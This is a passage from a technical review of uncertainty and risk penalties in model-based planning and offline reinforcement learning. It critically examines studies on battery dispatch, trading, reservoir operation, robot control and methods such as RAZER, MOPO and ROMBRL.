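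Malisani and colleagues describe the penalized controller as more risk-averse and note that its advantage grew in the summer of 2022, when French electricity prices were unusually high. But they report only the total bill, and the objective contains no penalty for variation in cost. A simpler explanation is that the penalty stopped the controller from reacting too strongly to details of a small set of scenarios. They also chose α on 59 days from May to July 2024, after the test period had ended in January 2024. The tuning and test days therefore did not overlap, but an operator in 2022 could not have used the tuning data. Every positive α they tried on those days beat having no penalty, so the improvement probably does not depend on one particular value, but it is unknown whether it carries over to other buildings.

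### When noise barely matters

In one study of a home battery, forecast noise did little harm even without a hedge. Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and Hobbs (2026), in *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch*, trained a neural network to run a 10 kWh battery in a house with solar panels. The network made a new plan every hour from the battery's true charge and a 24-hour forecast. With accurate forecasts, electricity and battery wear cost $41.33 for a simulated week, compared with $38.65 for a much slower model predictive controller.

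They then multiplied each solar and demand forecast by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.30, and averaged the results over five sets of random draws. Regret, the extra cost relative to the slower controller, rose from $0.0160 to $0.0166 per hour, an increase of 3.75%. Over the week, the noise added about 10 cents, or 0.24% of the total cost, while the network's own imperfections added about 27 times as much.

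Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to replanning from the true charge. The type of noise may matter at least as much. It left electricity prices exact, and prices largely determine when a battery should charge. Under net metering, a household sells surplus electricity back to the grid. If the buying and selling prices are both π_k in hour k, the bill for demand d, solar production s, charging c and discharging e is

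$$\sum_k \pi_k(d_k-s_k)+\sum_k \pi_k(c_k-e_k).$$

The battery affects only the second sum, which contains neither demand nor solar production. If the buying and selling prices are equal, even a large error in forecasting demand or solar production therefore leaves the best schedule unchanged. The study's model allows the two prices to differ, and an error then matters mainly when it changes whether the house is buying or selling.

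Multiplying by a random factor also leaves a forecast of zero at zero, so the solar forecast was always exact at night. A forecast that was 30% too high in every hour would be a harder test, because replanning does not remove an error that all the forecasts share.

### Discounting a noisy forecast

Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) also added noise to prices in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*. They simulated a wind farm that paid a penalty when it produced less than it had promised and could use a battery to cover the shortfall. The controller knew the current price and gap between actual and promised production, and received noisy forecasts of both for up to three steps ahead. The noise again multiplied the true values, with a standard deviation from 0 to 100% of each value.

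Their planner hedges by estimating likely future prices and wind from the forecast and their usual pattern, without adding a penalty for risk. Suppose prices average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecast with an error standard deviation of 20 predicts 80. If prices and forecast errors are normally distributed, the best estimate is 56. A planner that only adds noise to the forecast would still center its particles on 80, however much noise it added.

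The need for this correction depends on the forecaster. A forecast that equals the truth plus noise, as in this test, is too extreme on average and needs to be shrunk toward the mean. Predictions from a forecaster trained to minimize squared error should already be shrunk this way, so adding noise around them, as FinPILOT does, can be appropriate.

Finding the best plan exactly is computationally intractable in general when the planner sees two or more steps ahead, so Pla and colleagues approximated it with eight sampled sets of forecast information. They compared this planner with three others over 3,000 time steps and ten draws of forecast noise:

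- ordinary model predictive control, which takes the forecasts at face value;
- BOLA, which also takes them at face value but carries out a whole block of actions before it replans;
- BOLA-Bayes, which corrects the forecasts but still acts in blocks.

Pla and colleagues report that their planner performs substantially better than the existing algorithms. Correcting the forecasts may account for only part of the advantage, because the planner also estimates the value of stored energy beyond the forecast window, which ordinary model predictive control leaves out here. The comparison with BOLA-Bayes does not isolate the effect of replanning either, because the two methods also estimate future value differently.

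The noise again made the planner's task fairly easy. At a noise level of 30%, the forecast had the wrong sign only about once in 2,300 cases, so the planner almost always knew whether to expect a surplus or a shortfall. Even at 100%, the sign was right 84% of the time. The planner also knew the true noise level. Pla and colleagues leave biased errors and errors that persist over time to future work.

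### Planning for the worst 5% of returns

*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the combination in FinPILOT, because it takes many possible futures from a probabilistic forecaster and scores actions by their bad outcomes. The paper applies the method to trading and to ordering stock for a fashion retailer. At the start of each episode, the planner draws one model of the environment from its current beliefs and plans as if that model were true, a technique called Thompson sampling. It then ranks actions by the CVaR of their simulated returns, calculated over the worst 5% in one setting.

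The trader could hold cash, an S&P 500 index fund or a bond fund, and paid 0.02% on changes in position. Koren and colleagues trained on the first 70% of data from 2000 to 2024 and tested on the last 15%. The table compares UAMDP with three of their six baseline forecasters. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, and the maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak.

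| Method | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.16 | 5.15% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 1.45 | 9.46% |
| PatchTST | 1.54 | 12.14% |
| UAMDP | 1.74 | 5.08% |

Koren and colleagues emphasize that UAMDP cut the drawdown from 12.1% to 5.1%, but the 12.1% is from the baseline with the deepest drawdown. The Gaussian process's drawdown was almost as small as UAMDP's, though its Sharpe ratio was much lower.

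Koren and colleagues also describe the Sharpe ratios as daily, which cannot be right. If returns were normally distributed, a daily ratio of 1.74 would mean gains on 96% of days, but UAMDP gained on only 57%. The figures look more like annual ratios. If so, with a test of just under four years, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, which is large compared with UAMDP's lead of 0.2 over PatchTST. The methods traded in the same market, so the difference between their ratios may be estimated more precisely than either ratio, and Koren and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant.

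The evidence for the CVaR objective itself is weaker. Removing it lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.262, enough to put UAMDP below PatchTST, and lowered the retailer's service level by 0.067. Removing Thompson sampling instead lowered both by the same amounts. Two different changes are unlikely to have effects that match to three decimal places on two unrelated tasks. Koren and colleagues suggest that exploration and risk aversion work together, but that would not explain such a close match. An error in the table seems more likely, in which case the figures for at least one of the removals are wrong.

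Noise reduced performance far more in trading than in the home battery. When Koren and colleagues added 30% noise to the input data, UAMDP's average reward fell from 0.12 to 0.06, a loss of 50%, although they report it as 44%. A baseline with the Temporal Fusion Transformer lost 72%. The battery and trading results involve different kinds of noise, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect noise to matter more in trading, because a home battery can get most of its savings from known prices, while a trader who moves in and out of the market needs the forecast to tell good days from bad ones.

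### Counting forecasts above a storage limit

Dam operators have a simpler downside measure. A reservoir used for both water supply and flood protection must be fairly full by summer but keep enough empty space for the next storm. Traditional rules set a maximum level for each date, whatever the forecast, so operators may release water in winter and then run short in a dry spring.

Delaney, Hartman and colleagues (2020) simulated an alternative way to operate Lake Mendocino in California in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multipurpose Reservoir in Northern California*. Their forecast consists of 61 possible sequences of river flow over the next 15 days. For each sequence, a program calculates on which days the lake would exceed a storage limit. If the share of sequences above the limit on any day exceeds the share tolerated for that day,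 the operators release enough water to reduce it to the tolerated share. The tolerated share is larger for days further ahead, so the operators can wait for a better forecast before releasing water.

Delaney and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts reconstructed for 1985 to 2010. Median storage on 10 May, the end of the flood season, was 33% higher than under the existing rules, without a marked change in how often places downstream flooded. The hedge allowed the operators to be less cautious because the existing rules kept space empty even when no storm was forecast.

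Counting the sequences that exceed a limit ignores the size of the excess, so a sequence that barely passes the limit counts as much as one that would send water over the dam. Downside variance gives the larger excess more weight. A fixed limit has the advantage that the count rises when all the sequences become wetter by the same amount, which leaves downside variance unchanged.

A fixed limit does not protect against an unnoticed bias. Suppose the forecast levels are normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation below the limit, so that about 16% of the sequences exceed it. If all the forecasts are too low by 0.6 standard deviations, the true probability of exceeding the limit is 34%, and operators who tolerate 20% would keep water they should release.

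A small ensemble can also miss rare floods. If a storm has a 1% chance of filling the lake past its limit, there is a 54% chance that none of 61 independent sequences will include it. The historical test has a similar gap, because a flood that occurs once a century on average has only a 23% chance of occurring in any 26-year period.

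## Penalties in planners that keep collecting data

A robot that learns while it works finds out what an action does only by trying it. A penalty on uncertain plans stops its planner from exploiting errors in the model, but it also steers the robot away from the data that would correct those errors. Caution does not reduce the information available at Lake Mendocino or to FinPILOT. The lake's operators find out how far the river rises no matter how much water they release, and FinPILOT receives the next day's share prices whether or not it trades.

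Suppose a planner chooses between two plans in each of 100 episodes. The model predicts a value of 1 for the familiar plan, which is correct and has no uncertainty. For the unfamiliar plan, it predicts 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty weight of 0.5 lowers that score to 0.9, so the planner never tries the unfamiliar plan and the model's uncertainty never shrinks. If that plan is really worth 1.5, the planner earns 50 less over the 100 episodes than it would have by always choosing it. If the plan is really worth 0, and one trial is enough to reveal this, a planner without a penalty tries it once, earns 1 less than the familiar plan would have given, and corrects the model.

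New data therefore tends to correct overestimates, but underestimates can last forever. This is why some methods add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. If the two cases above are equally likely, the penalty is worthwhile only when the loss from a failed trial exceeds 50, for example because the robot breaks.

### Seeking ignorance and avoiding noise

A planner can apply the bonus and the penalty to different kinds of uncertainty. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues first presented such a planner, RAZER, in 2021 and describe it in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023). RAZER uses the same kind of ensemble as PETS, but PETS scores a plan by its average cost over the particles, regardless of their spread.

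Suppose one ensemble member predicts that a robot's next position will be 1.0 and another predicts 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Particles drawn equally from both have a variance of 0.08, half from the predicted noise and half from the disagreement between the members. More data would bring the two predictions together and remove the half due to disagreement. A penalty on the total spread discourages visits to windy and unvisited places alike, although a visit would reduce the uncertainty only in the unvisited ones.

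RAZER estimates the two parts separately. Let μ_k and Σ_k be the mean and variance that member k predicts, and let x̃_b be the state of particle b, whose current member is k(b). The aleatoric part A is the average predicted variance over the B particles:

$$A_{t+1}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Sigma_{k(b)}(\tilde x_{t,b},u_t)$$

The epistemic part E is the variance of the predictions across the members:

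$$E_{t+1}=\operatorname{Var}_k[\mu_k(\bar x_t,u_t)]+\operatorname{Var}_k[\Sigma_k(\bar x_t,u_t)]$$

For E, every member receives the same average state x̄ and the same action u. If the members received the scattered particles instead, their predictions would differ because of the noise, even if the members were identical. The planner then minimizes

$$\text{expected cost}+w_a\sum_t\sqrt{A_t}-w_e\sum_t\sqrt{E_t}\,,$$

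where w_a sets the penalty for noise and w_e the bonus for ignorance. A separate term adds a large cost whenever the estimated probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a chosen limit.

Vlastelica and colleagues built a small maze to test the two terms. An agent has to cross from one platform to another over one of three bridges without falling into lava. The longest bridge has walls, a shorter one has none, and the shortest is exposed to strong, random crosswinds. PETS crossed the unwalled bridge without wind and then stopped exploring, so its model learned little about the rest of the maze. With the bonus, the agent visited far more of the maze.

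They then gave both planners the same model, trained on data collected with the bonus, and ran each planner 50 times. PETS reached the goal in 58% of runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge and usually fell. RAZER reached it in up to 96%, depending on w_a. When w_a was very large, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly.

PETS also simulates the wind, but the risk of falling lowers a plan's score only if one of the particles falls. If the wind blows the agent off in 20% of crossings and the planner tests each plan on five particles, no particle falls in 33% of tests. A planner that compares many risky crossings will therefore find some that look safe and choose one of those, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. RAZER's penalty uses the variance that the ensemble members predict, so it applies even when no particle falls. More particles might have given PETS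 part of the same benefit without a penalty.

In a second test, a simulated running robot learned its model from scratch, and its actions became noisy above a certain speed. The noise penalty produced higher returns sooner, because without it the robot sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower. Vlastelica and colleagues replaced the learned model with noisy copies of the simulator for the remaining two tasks, in which a robot arm moved a box and a four-legged robot leaned over an obstacle. The arm learned to slide the box across the table where its grip was unreliable, and dropped it in fewer than 20% of trials. Because the planner could simulate the noise correctly, that result provides no evidence about how it handles errors in a learned model.

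RAZER's method has two other limits. Its penalty adds up uncertainty in the predicted states, so noise in a variable that does not affect the return still counts against a plan. And with too little training data, its noise estimates can be too high, which keeps the agent out of safe places, or too low, which lets it into dangerous ones. The agent therefore has to explore before the penalty becomes reliable, and on a real machine that exploration could do the damage the penalty is supposed to prevent.

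### Averaging before penalizing

EfficientTDMPC, the planner that the plan-scoring formula came from, also has an ensemble, made up of four dynamics heads and two value heads. The dynamics heads are separate networks that predict the next state, and the value heads estimate the reward after the horizon. Each pairing of a dynamics head with a value head gives one estimate of a plan's return, and the planner averages all eight. When it chooses actions for the robot, it also averages over rollouts of one to six steps.

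Averaging can make a planner exploit errors less, without any penalty. If the errors of the four dynamics heads are independent, their average has half the standard deviation, so the optimizer's curse is half as large. Averaging does not remove errors that all the heads share. It also affects exploration less than a penalty does, because it does not lower a plan's score merely for disagreement between the heads.

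Evers and colleagues measured this on four tasks. For each task, they loaded agents saved during training and planned three actions ahead from each of 512 stored states, once with a single dynamics head and a single value head, and once with the average over all heads. They then carried out the planned actions in the simulator and compared the results with those of the action the agent's policy would have chosen.

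Single heads predicted that the plans made with them would do far better than the policy's action. In the simulator, those plans did much worse than predicted, and often worse than the policy. Plans made with the average had a smaller predicted advantage, which was closer to the simulator's result.

However, Evers and colleagues used the simulator to check only the first three steps. For later steps, they again used the learned value heads, so an overestimate shared by both heads would inflate the predicted result and the supposedly true one equally. They also scaled the differences from three steps to a 500-step episode, which multiplies any gap by about 167.

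Less exploitation did not clearly improve performance. Adding the dynamics heads to BMPC, the earlier planner on which EfficientTDMPC builds, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from chance in six runs on each of four tasks. The complete EfficientTDMPC method did better than BMPC, but it includes several other changes.

### Penalizing plans that nobody will try

EfficientTDMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner. The planner's old decisions become outdated as the model improves, so the program regularly replans from stored states and trains the policy on the new decisions, which the robot never carries out. If a model error makes a bad action look good while the robot is acting, the robot tries it, and the new data help to correct the model. Replanning from stored states yields no new data to correct the error, so the policy learns the bad action. The program also uses the policy's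 actions to train the value heads, which can spread the error further.

Evers and colleagues therefore apply their penalty only to this replanning. If Q_ij is the estimate from dynamics head i and value head j, and Q̄ is the average of all N = 8 estimates, the planner maximizes

$$\bar Q-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i,j}(Q_{ij}-\bar Q)^2}\,.$$

The square root is the standard error of the average, which equals the standard deviation of the eight estimates divided by √8. The penalty weight of 10 for humanoid robots therefore deducts about 3.5 standard deviations. FinPILOT's weights are far smaller, but they multiply the spread of possible outcomes, whereas this one multiplies disagreement about the average outcome.

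The formula treats the eight estimates as independent, although each head contributes to several of them. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the standard error too small. The shortfall depends on which heads disagree. The formula gives 65% of the correct standard error if all the disagreement comes from the four dynamics heads, but only 38% if it all comes from the two value heads. The penalty is therefore weakest against errors in the value heads, the same errors that the simulator test could not fully expose.

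Evers and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 on three tasks. Moderate weights substantially improved a humanoid's walking but had mixed effects on an arm reaching for a target. Larger weights made a simulated dog run less well. The final method uses the penalty for HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a humanoid robot with hands, but not for the DeepMind Control Suite, which contains the other two tasks. The latest version uses the penalty only on tasks that can end early.

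Another experiment tested whether the penalty should apply to all planning. It compared the standard method, on four HumanoidBench tasks, with a version that used the same penalty weight during both data collection and evaluation. Applying the penalty more widely did not improve performance.

One would expect this result if caution during data collection is harmful, but the experiment does not establish that it is. The wider penalty applied during both data collection and evaluation, so harm from one could have cancelled a benefit from the other. The two versions also differ less than they seem to, because when the planner chooses an action for the robot, 24 of its 512 candidate sequences come from a policy that learned from penalized plans. Adding the penalty only at evaluation would show whether caution helps once learning is over.

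### The best, middle or worst of five predictions

A planner with an ensemble can also rank plans by the highest, middle or lowest of the predicted returns. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) compares such rules. In its planner, GTP, a generative model proposes whole sequences of actions, and five learned dynamics models predict the return of each sequence.

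Three invented plans show how the rules differ. A low number means that a model predicts a fall.

| Plan | Predicted returns | Highest | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A planner that uses the highest prediction rates A and B equally and prefers both to C. A planner that uses the median chooses A, ignoring the one model that predicts a fall, and one that uses the lowest chooses C. If the predictions are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. Using the highest prediction therefore resembles adding a bonus of 1.16 standard deviations for disagreement, and using the lowest resembles subtracting the same amount as a penalty.

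By default, GTP uses the highest prediction when it acts and the median when it calculates training targets. Like EfficientTDMPC, it uses optimistic estimates when the robot will test the plan and more cautious ones otherwise.

The default worked poorly on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose episode ends as soon as it becomes unstable. The planner chose sequences that scored well under one model but failed after a small prediction error. Switching to the median for acting and the lowest prediction for training targets improved returns substantially. Both rules changed together, so it is unclear which change mattered more. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* uses this more cautious pair of rules for every locomotion task that can end early, and the default for the running half-cheetah and tasks in which an arm moves objects.

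A separate test on a two-legged walker changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the mean return and its standard error over five runs.

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 5,546 ± 201 |
| Less cautious training targets | 3,567 ± 489 |
| Less optimistic acting | 5,238 ± 206 |
| One dynamics model instead of five | 1,998 ± 475 |

Caution in the training targets clearly helped. The final returns with more and less optimistic acting differed by only about one standard error, so they could be equal. But the learning curve with less optimistic acting stayed below that of the full method for most of training, which suggests that the more cautious robot needed more data to reach a similar level. The walker can fall, so the full method's "optimistic" rule was presumably the median, and the test therefore provides little evidence about acting on the highest prediction.

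GTP also gives less weight to uncertain predictions without lowering them. It calculates training targets from rollouts of several lengths and gives more weight to the lengths at which its five models' predictions vary less. The weight for length h is proportional to exp(1/σ_h²), where σ_h² is the variance of the five predictions. A drawback is that the weights depend on the unit of reward. If two lengths have variances of 1 and 2, the first gets 62% of the weight. Rewards ten times as large would make the variances 100 and 200, and the two lengths would get almost equal weight. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the first length would get practically all of it.

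### Caution that follows recent errors

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Comparing predictions with what actually happened can. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, use this comparison to decide how cautious a controller should be. After every step, the controller measures the size s_k of its latest prediction error and updates a running average:

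$$\bar s_k=(1-\rho)\,\bar s_{k-1}+\rho\, s_k$$

When this average rises, the controller keeps farther from obstacles and increases the penalty for coming too close. It also searches a narrower range of actions and relies less on the predicted differences between plans.

The last change works through the temperature, τ. The controller simulates many candidate plans and blends them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−cost/τ). If two plans have predicted costs of 10 and 12, the lower-cost plan gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 62% at τ = 4. If the model is wrong and the plans are equally good, the higher temperature does less harm.

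Yoon and Kim show that model errors change the weights by at most 2Cs̄/τ in total, where C measures how sensitive the costs are to model error. They set the temperature to τ = τ₀(1 + κs̄), where τ₀ and κ are constants. This keeps the bound below 2C/(τ₀κ) however large the prediction errors become, at least until the temperature reaches its upper limit.

Yoon and Kim's formula for the extra distance to keep from obstacles is harder to use. If the model carries disturbances forward unchanged, the formula multiplies the average error by N/ρ over N steps. For ten steps and ρ = 0.2, an average error of 1 cm requires 50 cm of extra distance, plus an allowance for sensor noise. In practice, they suggest adding a tuned multiple of the average error, up to a fixed maximum. This keeps the controller usable, but their safety guarantee no longer applies if the added distance is smaller than the formula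 requires.

In simulations of a moving point and a two-joint arm, the method kept larger safety margins and succeeded more often than the standard controller. The proofs assume that the model does not become less accurate within the planning horizon, which limits what the method can anticipate. For example, a battery controller entering its first freezing night starts with the small average error from a mild autumn. With ρ = 0.2, the average reflects only 20% of a sudden increase in error after one step and 67% after five.

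The running average is also the same for every candidate plan, so it cannot show which plans the model predicts badly. The extra distance still changes the ranking, because it affects only plans that pass near an obstacle. The controller uses only the size of the error, so it becomes more cautious when the bias is constant, even where it could correct the forecast instead.

A planner that narrows its search when model error is high can widen it again as the model improves, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same. Yoon and Kim also describe a version that refines the model between episodes. But while the model is wrong, the narrower search keeps the robot close to its previous plan, so the new data may cover little else. The average error can also fall simply because the robot stays in familiar states. The controller would then widen its search without any new data about the places the robot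 had avoided.

### Choosing a level of risk

A designer can instead fix the level of risk in advance. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) simulated a robot arm that inserts an object into a partly filled slot. The arm's camera locates the slot only roughly. The controller represents this uncertainty with particles, each with a possible slot position that stays fixed throughout a rollout. As new camera images arrive, the controller raises the weights of the particles that fit them.

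For each candidate plan and particle, the controller calculates the smallest clearance along the path, which is negative if there is a collision. It then averages the clearance over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, and requires this average to be at least zero. The best of those cases then cannot be negative, and neither can any of the remaining 95%. The plan therefore avoids a collision with at least 95% probability, provided that the particles represent the uncertainty correctly. The score also includes the mean cost and the CVaR of the cost.

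The chosen level strongly affects both the required clearance and the chance of collision. If the clearance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 mm, a limit on the worst half of cases requires an average clearance of 4.0 mm and leaves a 21% chance of collision. A limit on the worst 5% requires 10.3 mm and leaves a 2% chance. Enwerem and colleagues describe the first setting as roughly risk-neutral, although it requires some clearance.

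At high risk aversion, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials without any contact violations. At a risk-neutral setting, it succeeded in 55%. Caution improved the success rate in this task because a collision can ruin the insertion. A third controller, which limited the probability of a collision, succeeded in 50% of trials. But it planned from a single estimate of the slot's position, so this result does not show that CVaR is better than a probability limit when both use the same particles.

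A cautious arm doesn't necessarily learn more slowly, because the camera still provides information about the slot while the arm keeps its distance. In this respect, the controller is more like FinPILOT than like a robot that must try an action to learn its effect. However, the controller has no incentive to look for a better view, because its score doesn't reward information.

The probability guarantee covers one plan at a time, but the controller replans after every step. Enwerem and colleagues extend the guarantee across plans by adding up the risk permitted for each. At 5% per plan, the sum reaches 100% after 20 plans, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The controller they ran also replaces the strict requirement with a penalty estimated from a limited number of particles, so even a single plan can violate the limit.

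## Penalties when learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, such as a year of logs from a battery or a robot, without collecting new data. Penalizing uncertain plans therefore cannot reduce the data available to the learner, whereas it does in a planner that explores. Mistakes also do more harm, because there is no new data to correct them.

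In the earlier example, the choice is between a familiar plan worth 1 and an unfamiliar plan that the model values at 1.4, repeated over 100 episodes. If the unfamiliar plan is really worth 0, a planner that learns from its trials loses only 1, but a policy trained on fixed data keeps choosing the bad plan and loses 100. If the unfamiliar plan is worth 1.5, both lose 50 when a penalty rules it out. If the two cases are equally likely, the penalty increases the expected loss for the planner that learns from its trials and reduces it for the policy trained on fixed data.

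### A lower bound on the real return

*MOPO* (2020) introduced one of the standard penalties for this setting. MOPO trains an ensemble of models on the records, simulates short rollouts in it, and trains a policy on the simulated steps. Before training, it replaces each reward r by

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of action a in state s.

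The argument for this penalty starts from the difference between simulated and real returns. Let J be a policy's average real return and Ĵ its average return in the model. Let G(s, a) be the model's error for one step, measured in value: the average real value of the next states that the model predicts, minus the average real value of the next states that actually follow. Now imagine a run that starts in the model and switches to reality after j steps. Delaying the switch by one step changes the average return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at that step. Adding up these changes gives

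$$\hat J-J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The average runs over simulated rollouts, so the learner could calculate it if it knew G. It does not, because G depends on the real dynamics. MOPO therefore assumes that the uncertainty estimate bounds the error, so that |G(s, a)| ≤ c·u(s, a) for some constant c. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out the same assumption and the resulting penalty weight, λ = γc. Under that assumption,

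$$J\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The penalized score is then a lower bound on the real return, so the policy with the highest score has the best guarantee. That policy also cannot be much worse than a good policy that stays near the data. If another policy has a total discounted penalty of U, MOPO's policy earns at least that policy's real return minus 2U. One U covers the possible gap between the other policy's real and simulated returns, and the other is the penalty itself. For example, if a policy with a real return of 100 has a total penalty of 5, MOPO's policy earns at least 90.

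All of this depends on u bounding the true error everywhere the policy might go. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the bound involves the policy's value under the real dynamics, which is unknown, and that MOPO in practice substitutes a heuristic based on its ensemble. If all the ensemble members share an error, u can be far too small. The designer must also choose λ without knowing c, so the penalty gives no guarantee about the trained policy.

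Another weakness is that MOPO's penalty counts uncertainty about the next state even where it does not affect the return.

### One aversion to both kinds of uncertainty

1R2R, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2023 in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, avoids that weakness by measuring uncertainty through its effect on value. At each simulated step, it draws several candidate next states from the ensemble. The candidates vary because the members' predictions differ and because each member predicts random variation. The method estimates each candidate's value and picks the next state at random, giving low-value candidates higher probabilities. A risk measure such as CVaR sets these probabilities.

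Suppose the four candidates have values of 9, 8, 8 and 3. Their mean is 7, while CVaR on the worst half gives 5.5. The score is the same whether the 3 comes from a cloud to which every member gives some probability or from a single member that predicts an overheated battery. If all four candidates had a value of 7, the action would incur no penalty, however much the predicted states differed.

RAZER, the planner in the windy-bridge example, rewarded epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and penalized aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. When the data are fixed, a policy gains nothing by visiting unknown states, so a method can penalize both, as 1R2R does. The epistemic penalty keeps the policy near the recorded data, and the aleatoric penalty steers it away from actions with highly variable outcomes. However, a single setting controls both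 penalties, so a battery owner who accepts the risk from weather but not from an untested charging pattern cannot penalize only the second. 1R2R also applies its risk measure at every step, which can be much more conservative than applying one to the total return.

### Training against the worst plausible model

Chen, Venugopal and Schneider (2025) object in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that ensemble penalties are heuristics without formal guarantees. Their method, ROMBRL, trains the policy without a disagreement penalty. The policy learns to do well in the worst model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and ROMBRL updates this model as the policy changes.

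"Almost as well" means that the model's average log-likelihood on the recorded states and actions is at most ε below that of the best-fitting model. If the best-fitting model predicts a quantity with a standard deviation of s, shifting every prediction by b lowers the average log-likelihood by b²/(2s²), so the adversary can introduce a constant bias of up to s√(2ε). With ε = 0.0025, this limit is 0.07 standard deviations, the same radius as FinPILOT's penalty in the linear case with λ = 0.10.

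The resemblance does not hold where data are scarce. If the bias affects only a region that contains 1% of the records, the same ε allows a shift ten times as large, or 0.7 standard deviations. Where there are no records, ε sets no limit. The adversary can therefore do the most damage to policies that go outside the data. It can also introduce an error that every ensemble member would have missed.

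Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than any other policy whose states the data cover, if the true model is among those allowed. The limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but for ε = 0.0025 the limit exceeds 1,000 even with perfect coverage.

An earlier method, RAMBO, also trains against an adversarial model, but it alternates between improving the policy and worsening the model, holding each fixed while it changes the other. In ROMBRL, the policy's update accounts for how the model will change in response. This should make training more stable, because the policy does not keep adapting to a model that is about to change.

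To test existing offline methods, Chen and colleagues added random noise to every state transition in nine simulated robot tasks. The noise had zero mean and a standard deviation of 5% of the change in state. They found that leading methods were not robust even to this small amount of noise. They then evaluated ROMBRL on twelve noisy robot tasks and three plasma-control tasks in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, and reported state-of-the-art performance.

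Independent noise is a mild test for a method designed to handle persistent errors. If the system carries disturbances forward unchanged and nothing corrects them, 100 steps of independent noise add up to about half of one step's movement, while a constant 5% error over the same period adds up to five steps' movement. The test is therefore stronger evidence that ROMBRL protects against noisy transitions than that it protects against a biased model.

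### Failure with a perfect model

MOPO's argument attributes the gap between simulated and real returns to model error, but model error is not the whole problem. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and the existing methods failed completely. The true dynamics have no model error, so an uncertainty penalty had nothing to penalize.

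Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts that these methods use to limit compounding error. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, so rollouts can reach some distant states only on their last step. Training uses the estimated value of such a state to update the estimate for the state before it, but never updates the distant state's own estimate, because no simulated step starts there.

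Suppose every state has a true value of 0, but the value network assigns 10 to a state at the edge of the data. With γ = 0.99, training raises the value of the state before it to 9.9 and the one before that to about 9.8. The policy learns to head for the edge, and no later training step reduces the 10. A robot that was still collecting data would go there and find no reward, and training on that experience would lower the estimate.

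This changes the explanation for MOPO's success. States at the edge tend to be far from the data, where the models in the ensemble also disagree, so a penalty on disagreement keeps the policy away from them. On this explanation, the penalty helps mainly by suppressing bad value estimates and only partly by compensating for bad predictions of the next state. A better model would reduce the disagreement, so the penalty would protect less, but the edge states would still exist. Sims and colleagues instead make the value estimates cautious by using an ensemble of value functions.

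A planner that ends its rollouts with a learned value has a similar weakness. If FinPILOT's estimate of profits after day 50 is $1,000 too high on every particle, the score rises by about $610, but the penalty does not change.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts cause the overestimates, longer ones should reduce them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called NEUBAY, which removes the penalty.

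NEUBAY treats each model in its ensemble as a possible world and trains one policy to do well on average across them. The policy conditions on everything observed since the start of the episode, so it can infer which world it is in and adapt. Adapting can correct a bad choice within the episode, but it cannot improve the model.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The records cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement about the second machine is about ten times as large. With a sufficiently large penalty, the policy always chooses the first machine and wins about 50 times. Without a penalty, it tries the second machine and then settles on whichever seems better. If ten trials are enough to tell which is better, the policy without a penalty wins about 3 fewer times when the second machine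 pays out 20% of the time, and about 30 more times when it pays out 80%.

Applying the idea to robots requires reliable long rollouts. In a rollout of H steps, the value estimate at the end has a weight of γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 adds 9.5 to the result after five steps, 3.7 after 100 and 0.07 after 500. But errors in the predicted states accumulate in the meantime, and NEUBAY limits them in several ways:

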